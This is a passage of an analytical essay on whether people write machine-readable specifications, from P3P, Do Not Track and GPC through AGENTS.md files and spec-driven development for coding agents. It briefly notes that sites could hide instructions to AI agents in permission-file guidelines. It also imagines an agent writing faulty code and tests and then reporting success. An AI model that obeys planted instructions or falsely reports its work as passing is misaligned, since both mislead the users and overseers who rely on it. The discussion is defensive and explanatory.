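The benefit of writing structured data need not be money. Unpaid volunteers write and correct the structured facts in Wikidata, a public database that Wikipedia and other projects use. They may do it because they are interested in a subject or enjoy fixing errors that many people would see. These motives don't apply as well to personal specifications. A stranger can look up a city's population to correct it, but has no way to look up a traveller's budget and little reason to care about it.

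The traveller has more reason to write a specification for her own agent. Suppose that without a limit the agent would overspend by $300 on one trip in 50. A limit that software enforces would then save her an average of $6 a trip, and typing "500" would take a few cents' worth of her time. If she had to spend an hour learning to write formulas, and valued that hour at $30, she would need to make more than five trips to come out ahead, so someone who travels once a year probably wouldn't bother.

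### When false statements pay too

The model doesn't account for whether statements are true. If a reader acts on a false statement as readily as on a true one, and the writer benefits either way, honesty gives the writer no advantage. FAQ labels had this weakness. Google's rules banned advertising in them and required the questions and answers to be visible on the page, but a visible answer can still be false or useless. PPC Land (2026), reporting on the end of FAQ results, describes how sites made up questions that no visitor had asked and filled the answers with links to their own pages. These answers weren't necessarily false, but they got the same extra space in the search results as helpful ones.

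Suppose, again with invented numbers, that honest labels bring Harbor House $450 a year, and that labels that hide the nightly fee bring in $750 because the rooms look cheaper. If the search engine catches the hotel with probability q and cancels the whole benefit, lying is worth $750 × (1 − q) on average. This is less than $450 only when q is above 40%, so at a lower detection rate, a hotel that cares only about money will hide the fee. With a fine or a ban from the search results, a lower detection rate would be enough to make honesty more profitable.

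The traveller who types 500 just to get past a required field is in a similar position, because the agent starts whether or not the number is true.

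## Can law or a gatekeeper make such statements work?

Search engines read schema.org labels because the labels improved their results. Companies have less reason to act on some other statements. For example, a website that sells visitors' data loses money each time it respects a request not to sell it, so it may ignore even a perfectly written request.

Outside pressure can make such statements work. A law can punish readers who ignore a statement, and a gatekeeper (a company that others can't easily avoid, such as a browser maker or a large email provider) can refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't written one. Regulators and companies have tried both on the web, mostly for privacy and security, and similar pressure could one day apply to AI agents and the people who use them.

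### How Internet Explorer rewarded nonsense

P3P (Platform for Privacy Preferences) was a format for websites to describe their privacy practices to software. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, recommended it in 2002. Each site's policy listed what data it collected, why, and who received it. Users set their preferences in the browser, which compared them with the policy. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) reports that Microsoft was the only browser maker to adopt P3P fully, and that about 10% of the sites in a 2003 sample had P3P policies.

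Microsoft also gave websites a reason to write them. Internet Explorer 6 to 8 used P3P to decide which cookies to accept. Cookies are small pieces of data that a site stores in the browser, often to recognise the visitor later. By default, the browser blocked third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the site the user is visiting, unless they came with a compact policy. This was a string of short codes summarising the sender's practices, such as TEL for telemarketing. The browser also blocked these cookies if the codes indicated that the sender used personal information without giving users a choice.

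Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, show how easily a site could satisfy this filter. It looked only for combinations of codes that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory. It ignored codes that didn't exist and never checked that the required ones were there. P3P policies also listed only what a site did, so a site that listed nothing appeared to collect nothing. Internet Explorer accepted all of these:

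```
AMZN           Amazon's policy: not a P3P code at all
DSP LAW        Facebook's policy: covers only how it settles disputes
CAO PSA OUR    found 2,756 times: omits the data collected and how
               long the site keeps it
```

A year earlier, Facebook's whole policy had been the invented code HONK. The third policy came from Microsoft, which suggested it on its support website to developers whose cookies the browser was blocking by mistake.

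In August 2010 Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them (34%) just by checking each policy against the rules of P3P. Internet Explorer's default settings let through 98% of the faulty policies. Six domains, some of which hosted many sites, produced about 40% of the errors, and the error rate falls to 24% when counted by domain. Most of the sites came from a search engine for people who cared about privacy, so the figures don't describe the web as a whole.

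Some policies followed every rule but were false. A blog post on O'Reilly's website recommended a string that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting", and 4,360 sites used it. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of these sites by hand and found a privacy policy in ordinary prose on only 15, none of which matched the codes. The researchers thought a stricter filter would have led companies to correct their errors but might also have produced more errors that software can't detect. The O'Reilly string suggests this worry was reasonable, since anyone who copied it would have passed the stricter filter too.

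The law could have made these statements more honest. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. That January, a lawyer had proposed a policy that would pass Microsoft's filter but include an extra code to disown the rest. Cranor (2002) objected on a P3P mailing list that the code meant "just kidding" and that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would probably consider the trick deceptive. Yet by 2010 the FTC had not acted against any company over a false machine-readable policy. Microsoft's filter penalized sites without a policy, but nobody penalized sites for posting a false one. Microsoft dropped P3P in 2016.

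### Do Not Track

With Do Not Track, users made the statement, and websites and advertisers had to read it. Once a user switched on a setting, her browser added the line `DNT: 1` to every request. In the cost and benefit model for schema.org, the cost of writing was almost zero. Mozilla reported in 2011 that 17% of US Firefox users had turned the setting on.

Recipients of the signal were also almost certain not to act on it. No law required them to, and advertisers would have lost data by complying. Hils and colleagues report that only nine companies made public statements about supporting the signal. A website could confirm that it respected the request, but no major browser displayed the confirmation, so users couldn't tell who was ignoring them.

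The two sides also disagreed about whether browsers should send the signal by default. When Microsoft announced that its browser would, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the industry's trade body, withdrew from the group writing the standard. Defaults are a problem for such statements because a request that a browser sends for everyone doesn't show what any particular user wants, which gives a reluctant recipient an excuse to ignore it. W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group* page records that the group closed on 17 January 2019.

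### The same signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC), which appeared as a draft in October 2020, is technically almost identical. The browser adds `Sec-GPC: 1` to its requests. The important difference is that California law requires the businesses it covers to treat the signal as a resident using their legal right to stop the sale or sharing of their personal information.

A yes-or-no signal leaves a lot open, so the regulator has had to write down what it means. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), an October draft of amended rules, does this with imaginary customers. Noelle's account settings at an online shop let it sell her data, but she then visits with GPC switched on. The signal overrides her settings, although the shop may point out the conflict and ask for her consent. Angela sends the signal while logged in and later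 logs in from a device that doesn't send it. The shop may not treat its absence as permission. Caleb sends the signal without logging in, so the business has to apply his request to his browser but not to an account that it can't connect to him.

Rules about conflicts, silence and scope would matter just as much for an AI agent. A user might forbid an agent to share her address and then ask it to order a parcel, or she might set a limit for it on her laptop but not on her phone. GPC users can send a very simple statement because somebody else has worked out how to handle such cases, and the same interpretation applies to everyone.

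### How many websites obey?

The most direct measure of compliance comes from *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examined sites that showed signs of selling or sharing data and recorded visitors' privacy choices in at least one of four standard places. In April 2024, 45% of those 3,566 sites recorded the opt-out correctly in every place they used, compared with 44% the previous December.

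*One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) tested whether websites record the request in a code that advertisers can read, as they often do with a visitor's choice. The ad industry has two such codes. The older one has four characters, and in `1YYN` the second Y means that the visitor has opted out. In late 2025, Aziz and Wilson used an automated browser in California to visit 7,896 popular sites. With GPC on, 46.6% of the sites that used the older code set it to opt-out, as did 47.2% of those that used the newer one. Hausladen and colleagues had found only 15% for the newer code in April 2024, so some sites seem to have improved.

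Many opt-outs then failed to reach advertisers. On sites that used these codes, 82.7% of advertisers never received one in the test without any opt-out. When Aziz and Wilson inserted correct opt-out codes into every page, half of the 20 busiest advertisers they examined still received them in fewer than 10% of requests. They also counted tracking pixels, which are invisible images that report a visit to another company. After an opt-out by any method, 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading these pixels and 57% to 64% loaded fewer. The rest loaded as many as before, or more.

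Not all of this breaks the law. A business may still pass data to a company that works only on its behalf, and the contracts that would show this are private. The same dispute arose over an audit by webXray, a firm whose founder used to work on privacy at Google. CalMatters (2026) reports that on more than 7,000 sites, the audit found Google tracking visitors despite the signal in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google replied that the audit misunderstood its products, and Microsoft that it needs some cookies for operational purposes. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray has a commercial interest, since it sells its tool to lawyers looking for privacy violations. The academic studies, which have no such interest, also found that many sites don't respect the signal.

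### Fines and the browser law

California has begun to punish companies more often. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million in a case that included failures to apply GPC fully. This was the largest penalty under the state's privacy law at that time, according to Clark Hill's *California Imposes Largest CCPA Fine to Date on Disney*. In November the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, fined FedEx $2.975 million. According to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), the company ignored opt-out signals and falsely stated that it didn't sell or share personal information. The vehicle maker Polaris, which had also ignored browser signals, settled for $910,986. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, describes a "Decline All" button on Polaris's website that set off a Meta tracking pixel.

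CalPrivacy published *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) a week after the FedEx decision. Hertz must now test every quarter whether opt-outs work on different browsers and devices, and publish how many of its opt-out requests come from browser signals. The same announcement covers Filson, a clothing retailer that paid only $217,987 because it couldn't afford more. But Filson must stop selling or sharing data from visitors' devices with advertising companies until it can certify that it complies.

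For a large company, orders like these may matter more than the fines. FedEx's fine is less than 0.01% of its annual revenue. The agency has also acted against only a handful of companies over these signals, while the studies suggest that thousands of sites ignore them. A company that thought only about fines could reasonably expect to ignore the signals without being penalized.

Only some browsers now offer the opt-out signal. California's AB 566 requires every browser to offer it by 1 January 2027, on phones as well as computers, as CalPrivacy's *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026) explains. The law also protects browser makers from liability if a website ignores the signal, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 566*. Users still have to choose to opt out, which avoids the argument over defaults that hurt Do Not Track.

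The state is also tightening the rules for recipients. Since January 2026, websites have had to confirm that they honoured a GPC request. Grigsby (2026) found in *GPC Opt Out* that many cookie banners do this so confusingly that he wondered whether it was deliberate. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) formally proposed rules that would name GPC and require sites to apply the signal before loading any trackers that sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027.

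The European Commission proposed something similar in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Websites would have to accept a visitor's consent or refusal in machine-readable form, and large browser makers would have to let users send it. The proposal exempts media companies, many of which depend on advertising, so some of the websites with the strongest reason to ignore the signal could lawfully do so.

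### When companies must write a statement

California's law puts pressure on the readers of such statements, while gatekeepers more often put it on the writers, as Internet Explorer did. One might expect pressure on writers to produce many statements, most of them empty, too permissive or wrong, and the record since P3P supports part of this.

The best result comes from ads.txt, a file in which a website lists the companies allowed to sell its advertising space. It stops fraudsters from selling space that they falsely claim is on a well-known site. The file spread quickly after 2017, when Google's ad-buying system began to refuse space from sellers that a site's file didn't list. Aziz and Wilson found a valid file on 2,412 of the 7,727 sites they checked (31.2%). A site has good reason to list every real seller, because it loses sales if it leaves one out, but it has less reason to keep the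 list short. Even an accurate file may not suit other uses. Aziz and Wilson wanted to use the files to recognise advertisers' web traffic, but some files gave a company's corporate address, such as google.com, when its ads came from another, such as doubleclick.net.

Email shows that a requirement to publish instructions can lead many people to publish the weakest ones allowed. The owner of a domain can publish a DMARC record to tell mailbox providers how to handle messages that claim to come from that domain but fail an authentication check. The owner can ask providers to do nothing, treat the message as suspicious or reject it. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began to require a record from bulk senders, and many more domains published one. However, the "do nothing" setting satisfies the requirement, and surveys have usually found it in more than half of all records, even though it doesn't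 ask providers to stop forged messages. With this setting, the owner can still receive reports about who is using the domain. It is also the safe choice for a company that doesn't know every service that sends email on its behalf, since a stricter record could block its own invoices.

Apple has required app developers to publish privacy labels since December 2020. The developer fills in a form about the data an app collects, and users see the answers in the App Store. For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch, Wessels and colleagues installed 1,687 apps and recorded what they transmitted before anyone interacted with them. At least 276, or 16%, sent data that their labels didn't declare. The true share is probably higher, since many apps collect data only once somebody uses them. Some of these developers may not have known what the advertising code in their apps was doing, but Apple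 still published their labels.

Content Security Policy (CSP) is evidence that compulsion doesn't explain all of this. A website sends the browser a list of which scripts may run on a page, and the browser should refuse to run a malicious script that an attacker inserts. Nobody forces most sites to write a policy, the site itself benefits, and browsers apply the rules exactly. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo et al., 2016) examined 26,011 different policies from about 1.7 million hosts and found that 94.68% of those that tried to restrict scripts failed to stop this kind of attack. Many allowed inline scripts, which sit directly in the page's code, where an attacker's script would also be. Others trusted a popular domain that hosted something an attacker could exploit.

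These sites had a motive to write strict policies, but doing so was difficult. Older pages are full of inline scripts, and a policy that bans them breaks the page at once, whereas a weak policy causes no visible problem until someone attacks. Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that, instead of maintaining a list of trusted domains, sites mark each trusted script with a random value that changes on every visit. In the Web Almanac's recent surveys, about nine out of ten script policies still include the setting that allows inline scripts, although browsers ignore it when a policy also uses these random values.

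So compulsion produces many statements, but it doesn't by itself explain why so many are poor. Their quality depends more on what happens to the writer afterwards. A website with a mistake in ads.txt loses income, so its owner fixes the mistake. A developer with a false privacy label, or a site with a weak script policy, may never notice any consequence. A strict script policy, however, can break something that day. An employer that required a spending limit for every AI agent could get numbers as meaningless as the 500 that the traveller typed just to get past a required field. To prevent this, the employer could compare each limit with what the task normally costs and query any large difference.

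### Signals for crawlers and AI agents

Website owners have also begun to address statements to AI systems. Most of these statements are modeled on robots.txt, a plain text file introduced in 1994 that lists which parts of a site automated programs may visit. The programs that read it are mainly crawlers, which collect pages for search engines and other services. A crawler can technically ignore the file, but *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the large search companies have followed it consistently. Search engines and websites both gain when pages appear in search results, so search companies have a reason to stay on good terms with site owners. Scrapers, which try to collect as much data as possible whatever the owner wants, often ignore the file.

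Some website owners now use robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI training, but it can only allow or forbid a visit. They can't use it to let a company summarise an article but not train a model on it. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing AIPref so that owners can express such choices to companies that collect data for AI.

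Those companies are in much the same position as the advertisers who received Do Not Track, because obeying a refusal means giving up data. They may comply to protect their reputation or to avoid lawsuits. EU copyright law gives them a stronger reason, because since 2019 it has let rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining, though for online content they have to do so in machine-readable form. A standard vocabulary would make it harder for an AI company to claim that it hadn't understood an opt-out. But an owner would still have to find out that a company had trained a model on her pages, which is harder to observe than a tracking pixel.

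The llms.txt file raises no such conflict, because an agent or coding tool that reads a site's simplified version does less work and loses nothing. But like schema.org, it needs a major service to read it, and a site owner can't use it to forbid anything.

Marro and colleagues propose a file that can. Their agent-permissions.json is for AI agents that click buttons and fill in forms on a person's behalf. Many sites now block all automated visitors because they can't tell helpful agents from harmful ones, and the file would give them a middle course. In simplified form, the Harbor House hotel might publish:

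```
read     any page                allowed
click    "Pay now" button        allowed if a human confirms
click    "Post review" button    allowed, at most 10 times an hour
guideline: agents MUST NOT send messages to other guests
```

The software that controls the agent's browser can enforce the first three lines by checking each click against the file and blocking disallowed ones before they reach the page. The second line is an "ask" rule written by the hotel instead of the traveller. The guideline is in prose because no single button corresponds to it, so the agent's model has to interpret it. Marro and colleagues warn that a malicious site could hide instructions to the agent in such a guideline, and advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text.

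The file would need support mainly from developers of agent software. Marro and colleagues think these developers would support it because agents that follow the rules should meet fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs. If popular software libraries checked the file by default, developers would have to switch the check off to ignore it. Marro and colleagues have built a Python library that reads the file and a tool that drafts one from an owner's instructions in plain English. However, they argue for compliance only from incentives and don't report a trial with real websites.

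The argument is most convincing for shops, booking sites and public services, which want agents to succeed. Marro and colleagues accept that sites funded by advertising have less reason to welcome agents. Even a booking site's interests can differ from its customers'. For example, Harbor House could forbid agents to open the page that mentions its $35 nightly fee. An agent that obeyed would book a weekend that cost more than the traveller had agreed to.

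A website also can't check compliance with every rule it publishes. Harbor House can count reviews and block an agent that posts an eleventh within the hour. But when an agent clicks "Pay now", the hotel sees the same click whether or not a human confirmed the payment.

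## Do programmers write specifications, for each other or for coding agents?

Programmers are the most likely people to write structured specifications. They work in formal notations all day, they have software that checks what they write, and a vague instruction can lead to hours of debugging. But most write only the kinds of specification that take little effort and are useful immediately. Since 2025 many have also written instructions for coding agents, almost entirely in prose.

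### One function, three specifications

Suppose a programmer at a travel site needs a function that takes a list of fares and a spending cap, and returns the cheapest fare within the cap. She could specify it in three ways, shown here in simplified form:

```
TYPE      cheapest(fares: list of int, cap: int) -> int or None

TEST      cheapest([310, 450, 620], cap = 500) == 310

CONTRACT  require  every fare in fares is at least 0
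          ensure   if the result is a number:
                       it is in fares
                       it is at most cap
                       no fare in fares is lower
                   if the result is None:
                       every fare in fares is above cap
```

The type specifies what kind of data the function takes and returns, so a type checker can flag any code that passes it a city name. The test gives the right answer for one example. The contract has a precondition (`require`), which the caller must satisfy, and postconditions (`ensure`), which the function must satisfy when it finishes. Together, these conditions determine the right answer for every list of fares.

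Suppose the function has a bug and returns the first fare within the cap instead of the lowest. It passes both the type check and the test, because 310 comes first in the test. The contract catches the bug as soon as a search lists a $450 fare before a $310 one. But contracts are easy to get wrong. Without the line "it is in fares", a function that always returned 0 would satisfy every remaining condition.

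| | Cost of writing it | What it catches | When it first helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | A few words | The wrong kind of data | Within seconds, in the editor |
| Test | One line per example | A wrong answer to that example | On the first run, and after every later change |
| Contract | Several conditions that cover every case | A wrong answer to any list the program meets | When a condition fails, which may be months later or never |

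The function itself takes about two lines of Python, so its contract is longer than the code.

### What spread and what stayed rare

Type annotations have spread even where programmers could leave them out. JavaScript, the main language of web pages, doesn't have them, and TypeScript is a version of JavaScript that adds them. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) sampled 36,184 active GitHub repositories (projects' files and their history) in ten popular languages. TypeScript was the main language in 13.8% of them and plain JavaScript in 10.3%. These figures don't show how thoroughly each project uses types, since TypeScript lets programmers skip them.

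Interface descriptions, which list the requests a web service accepts and the replies it returns, have spread for similar reasons. Other programmers need that information to use the service, and software can turn the description into documentation and working code.

Programmers still rarely write contracts, although doing so takes little extra skill. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) points out that anyone who can write a true-or-false expression in a program can write a contract. The language Eiffel has always supported contracts, and Java and C# have add-ons for them. The researchers looked for all open-source projects in these three languages with at least 30 revisions and contracts on at least 5% of the program's elements, and found 21. Of 44 Java projects that officially used JML, a notation for contracts, only six qualified.

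In most of the 21 projects, more than a third of the routines and classes had contracts, and programmers changed the contracts much less often than the code. But several of the projects were tools for verifying programs, so their developers were unusually interested in specifications. Bertrand Meyer, who designed Eiffel and co-wrote the study, rejects the claim that "real programmers don't write contracts". In *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), he cites earlier research that found programmers naturally include contracts once they have a notation and a method. That may well be true of people who choose such a notation, but most programmers haven't chosen one.

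Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is the best-known case of ordinary engineers writing formal specifications. Engineers there have used a language called TLA+ since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. In TLA+, an engineer describes the states a system can be in, the steps between them, and a property that must always hold, such as "no customer pays twice for one order". A program called a model checker then tries the possible sequences of steps in a small version of the design, including sequences with crashes, and reports any that break the property.

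*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker, 2014) gives two main benefits of writing a precise design. It forces the author to think more clearly, and tools can find errors in the design while the author is still writing it. No tool can do that for the usual design document, which consists of prose and diagrams. Amazon's engineers therefore benefit almost immediately from writing a precise design, as they do from writing types. They also have more at stake than most programmers, because a subtle bug in a storage service could lose a great many customers' data.

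The notation still matters. Many AWS teams, including those behind its S3 storage and DynamoDB database, now use the language P. According to its *Case Studies*, P describes a design as state machines that communicate with each other, which is how Amazon's developers already tend to think.

A formal check can miss bugs if its assumptions are wrong. The TLA+ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺* reports that only one microarchitecture bug reached silicon in the areas of Intel's chip designs that engineers had formally checked in advance. The engineers missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected part would never interact with certain protocols.

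### Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent doesn't know a project's habits, so developers write them down in a text file that the agent loads at the start of each session. The usual name is AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. A short one might read:

```
Run only the tests for files you changed. The full suite takes 20 minutes.
Indent with two spaces.
Never edit anything in the /generated folder.
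Keep functions simple and readable.
```

More than 60,000 public repositories have such a file, according to the AGENTS.md website, but these are still a minority. Galster and colleagues found that 2,853 of 32,564 well-engineered projects (9%) configured a coding agent in any way. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), a larger collection, reports the same for 4,738 of 36,710 (13%). The files are much more common in repositories where agents already contribute code. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 such repositories and found instruction files in 66.2% of the more popular half and 50.2% of the rest.

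Under the model that weighs effort against benefit for schema.org, developers have good reason to write these files. A reader is almost certain to use the file, the developer benefits on the next task, and most agents can write a first draft.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 files and classified the contents of a sample of 332 by hand. Shanto and colleagues classified the contents of 3,387 files.

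| Subject | Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Shanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% | 59.1% |
| Architecture | 68.1% | 54.6% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% | 71.0% |
| Security | 14.8% | 29.9% |
| Performance | 14.5% | 33.6% |
| "Do" and "don't" rules | no such category | 81.2% |

The higher figure for security doesn't prove that developers have become more careful, because the studies used different categories and the second averaged four file formats. In both studies, most files contained nothing about security.

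Many prohibitions have nothing to do with safety, so the last row may overstate how often developers restrict their agents for that reason. *ContextCov* (2026) quotes one from the instruction file for Microsoft's editor VS Code: "NEVER use `npm run compile` to compile TypeScript files". This rule protects the build process, and a developer might write it after watching an agent run the wrong command.

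Some developers keep updating these files, while others write them once. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that between 59% and 67% of files, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes), typically with one to three days between changes. Developers mostly added instructions and seldom deleted any. Among the 448 files for which Shanto and colleagues had histories, 40.4% had only one recorded change. For GitHub Copilot's files, 48.2% of updates came within two weeks of an agent's contribution that had failed or needed heavy review. This timing fits the idea that people write rules after something has gone wrong, though it doesn't prove that was their motive.

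Projects that use several agents often keep several instruction files, which can conflict. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject and found different guidance in 62. In Dawarich, a location-tracking app, one file has agents check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, and the other requires a rival tool, Biome.

### Do the files improve agents' work?

Controlled tests so far have found that instruction files have little or no effect on whether agents complete their tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories. Each agent tried each task with no instruction file, with the developers' file and with a file the agent had generated. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2%, but either change could be due to chance.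 The developers' files performed significantly better than the generated ones. Instruction files also raised the cost of running the agents by over 20% on average, because agents that followed the instructions did more testing and exploring.

In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found instead that these files reduced the median running time of OpenAI's Codex by 29% and its output by 17%. They had Codex recreate 124 small code changes with and without the projects' files, but didn't measure whether the resulting code was correct.

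Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex with and without context files, in 288 runs on up to 17 tasks. Claude Code passed in 53.3% of runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment was so small that it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. However, Khatri also examined the runs that nearly passed, and these suggest that the files made little difference because the agents generally weren't missing facts about the project. In one task, for example, the code had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure.

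One file in Khatri's test did seem to save time. It warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, and with it Claude Code ran the suite less often and finished about a quarter sooner. This fits the advice from Gloaguen and colleagues to include only what an agent couldn't learn elsewhere in the repository. Newer models have since replaced the ones in all these tests, and may need the files less or follow them better.

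Task success also doesn't show whether a restriction works. A developer who forbids an agent to touch customer data wants the agent to obey, and doesn't expect the ban to improve the code. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instructions from real files with the code agents later produced. They had a model write a small script to check each instruction, and could apply 2,053 of these scripts to relevant commits. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

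Those percentages are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and when one of the researchers reviewed 94 of the scripts, only 71.3% checked the instruction correctly. The scripts also can't show whether an agent ignored an instruction or misunderstood it. But even if the true failure rate were half as high, a developer couldn't rely on such a file to prevent something serious.

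### Spec-driven development

An instruction file covers a whole project. In spec-driven development, the developer also has a specification for each new feature before the agent writes any code. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes how this works in Spec Kit, a free set of tools from GitHub. Suppose the travel site wants to let customers set a budget:

1. The developer types `/specify` and a short request. The agent expands it into a detailed specification, which might include "If the flight and hotel together exceed the budget, show a warning before payment."
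2. She types `/plan`, and the agent writes a technical design, such as where to store the budget.
3. She types `/tasks`, and the agent splits the design into small jobs.
4. The agent writes the code, one job at a time.

In Spec Kit, the programmer is supposed to review and correct each document before going on. Spec Kit also has a "constitution" for principles that apply to every feature. Amazon's Kiro has a similar sequence of requirements, design and tasks. In both tools the documents have fixed sections, but these are written in ordinary prose.

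*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of the practice. It draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, discussions on Reddit and 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public repositories. Almost all the files date from 2025 or later. The repository count overstates serious use, since one automated account created 13,749 of them. Of 1,031 public projects with at least ten stars, a recognised licence and specifications from a known tool, only 266 had changed their specifications in ten or more commits.

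An estimated 82% of the specifications in those 266 projects describe new features, and practitioners commonly skip the process for small changes and urgent fixes. Skipping it is a sensible way to save time, but a small change can still break something important.

Evidence that the specifications improve the code is weak. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that projects in the top third for specification quality spent 11.8% of their commits on bug fixes, against 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had four times as many contributors, which may explain both the better specifications and the smaller share of bug fixes. Most of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study thought that agents worked more reliably with specifications, but they couldn't tell whether this was due to the specifications or to better models. One team on Reddit found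 that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and took about twice as long, but the team "couldn't prove it improved the code".

### Too much to read, and soon out of date

The most common objections concern reviewing the specifications and keeping them accurate. Agents draft most of them, so the burden on developers has shifted from writing to reading. Most users of the tools told Agarwal and colleagues that they read specifications only in part or had another agent review them. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, but there is little sign of the careful human review that the method relies on.

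Some makers of these tools reply that a concise specification is quicker to review than the code it replaces, but published specifications are often not concise. Spec Kit and OpenSpec, another popular tool, advise users to leave out how the program should work internally, yet 77.6% of the specifications include this. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the acceptance criteria (the conditions the finished feature must meet) and treat much of the rest as background for the agent.

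Several practitioners said that drafting a specification helped them discover what they wanted, because they noticed what they hadn't decided when the agent asked questions or wrote a mistaken draft. This benefit doesn't depend on the agent following the specification afterwards. If it is the main benefit, any habit of planning first might work as well.

Code can also fail to match its specification in two ways. The agent may write code that doesn't follow the specification, for example by showing the budget warning after payment. Or the code may match at first and change later while the specification stays the same. If the site starts to block purchases over the budget but the specification still calls for a warning, the next agent to read it may put the warning back.

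Some developers throw the specification away once the feature works, so that it can't mislead anyone. OpenSpec keeps a record of each change and merges it into a description of what the software currently does. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) proposes keeping the specification in the project and automatically checking the code against it. But comparing prose with code takes judgement, and one toolmaker told Agarwal and colleagues that a command for doing this worked about half the time. Even a reliable check would show only that the two disagree, and a person would still have to decide which was right.

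It's hard to tell how many specifications are out of date. Agarwal and colleagues found that 81.5% of the files had only one recorded commit, but many of these files describe a finished change and nobody means to update them. Moving a file also hides its earlier commits.

### Does prose count as success?

The spread of these files is encouraging evidence that people will write down what they want for a machine. Tens of thousands of projects have them, though no law requires it, and developers keep adding to many of them. Semantic Web advocates never got ordinary web authors to do the same. The main reason for the difference is probably that there are now coding agents to read the files, and they accept plain English.

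These files are much less useful for safety plans that need machine-checkable statements. Ordinary software could enforce two of the four lines in the example file, by checking indentation and blocking edits to the `/generated` folder. It could check the line about tests only if it had a record of the commands the agent ran. A person or a model would have to judge whether the code is "simple and readable".

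Real files are similar. Voria and colleagues used a model to extract 14,902 instructions, and it classified 44% as clear, practical and possible to check in the finished code. A researcher who reviewed a sample put the share at only 27.7%. Software that watched the agent's commands could check more of the instructions. But the researchers obtained acceptable checking scripts for 62.9% of the instructions that seemed checkable, and for only 48.5% of those about security.

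Developers could turn more of their prose instructions into enforced rules. *ContextCov* converts instructions into executable checks that give the agent feedback when it breaks an instruction. Several coding agents also support hooks, scripts that run at set points in the agent's work and can block forbidden actions. But Galster and colleagues found hooks in fewer than 20% of the repositories set up for each of the four main agents they could assess. Most of these projects relied on a prose file, often with nothing else.

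Tests are the one specification that software can check and programmers still use widely. Nearly all of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees relied on tests to verify an agent's code, but agents now write most of those tests. Agents can also draft formal specifications, as Anthropic's work on verified software libraries shows, so getting them right may soon matter more than the effort of writing them. If one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three. An agent that thought the travel site wanted the first fare within the cap could write the faulty function, put 310 first in the test, and report that everything had passed.

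## Do ordinary users set rules for their agents?

Programmers are unusually patient about writing instructions for machines, and even they mostly write them in prose. People who use an agent to book trips or sort email have less practice writing such instructions. The best evidence on how they would handle permission rules comes from an experiment by Yan, the source of the four categories of action in the Denver example. Participants set every rule they were offered, but in most of them they chose to have the assistant ask later. When it asked about something they hadn't requested, they usually said yes.

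### A simulated day with an assistant

In August 2026 Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, a paid research service, and excluded anyone who worked in software. The final sample was 113 people. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through one scripted day, with email and calendar tasks in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and some tidying up in the evening.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreaches, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the participant's private messages. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of these actions, but three groups controlled them in different ways:

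- **Approve each action.** The participant allowed or denied all 18.
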